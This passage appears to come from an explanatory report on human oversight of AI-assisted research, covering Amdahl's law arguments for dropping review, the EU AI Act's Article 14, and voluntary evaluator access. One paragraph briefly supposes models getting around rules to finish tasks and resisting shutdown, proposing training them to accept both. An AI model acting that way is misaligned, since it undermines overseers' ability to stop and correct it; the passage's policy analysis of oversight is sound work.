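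Dropping human review is attractive because it saves time. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project 100 times faster and people still do the last tenth at the old pace, the whole project gets only about nine times faster. Automating the last tenth as well would make it 100 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says code review has slowed its own work in this way. Someone who believes that faster research would bring cures sooner can reasonably think that every hour of human review makes patients wait longer for them.

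But the calculation assumes that the last tenth is only a delay. If people use that time to discover that an experiment measured the wrong thing, removing it would let the project reach a wrong answer 100 times faster. Automation is therefore easier to defend when mistakes waste few resources and do no lasting damage. Small open-source projects already run research loops without anyone reviewing the intermediate work, including one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains small language models on a single graphics chip. A failed experiment there wastes some computing time, but a hidden flaw in a leading laboratory's next model could affect everyone who uses it and the models it later helps to build.

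A company could also try to train its models to follow a code that puts human control ahead of finishing a task. The models would have to accept being shut down, and to let a task fail if they could complete it only by getting around a rule.

A model that followed this code would be easier to stop, but somebody would still have to notice a reason to stop it. The code would govern only how the models behave, so the company could still choose to review very little of their work. The company could also lose customers if its models gave up on tasks that a competitor's models finished.

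The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and institutions to slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that these effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. They distinguish what AI systems can do from how widely people use them, since an organisation may take years to start using an existing ability.

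Catalini and colleagues expect a company that can't check AI work to use it anyway, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many organisations would take years to rely on it. Each view may be right for different organisations. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it changes how it buys pumps. The commercial software firms in Chen and Stratton's data also kept reviewing, even though approvals took 56 percent longer. But an AI laboratory that uses its own models for research has fewer people to persuade and more to gain from speed, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection there.

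### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

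Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define how much an overseer has to understand. It also sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of mistakes that an overseer must catch. Suppose a company trains someone to oversee an AI system that screens job applications, gives them a stop button, and expects them to approve 400 decisions an hour, or one every nine seconds. It is hard to call that effective oversight, but the Act gives no number that a regulator could use to prove that it isn't.

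Article 14 probably wouldn't help the pump's engineers either. Chip design isn't among the listed high-risk uses, and the finished pump may contain no AI even though an AI system designed its chip. The supplier would still have to meet the ordinary safety rules for medical devices. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before an AI system goes on the market, which is the stage when laboratories use existing AI systems to build their successors.

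In the United States, the nearest equivalent is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic has also called for the government to require companies to provide this access. A legal requirement would make evaluators more independent, because those who need a company's permission may hesitate to report findings that would upset it.

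Auditors can also examine a company thoroughly without finding out whether anyone there understands the work its AI systems do. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for the standard check whether a company has the right management processes but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, not what its staff understand. Banks have some of the most developed rules for checking the models they rely on, but American regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised 2026 guidance because these were too new and changing too quickly.
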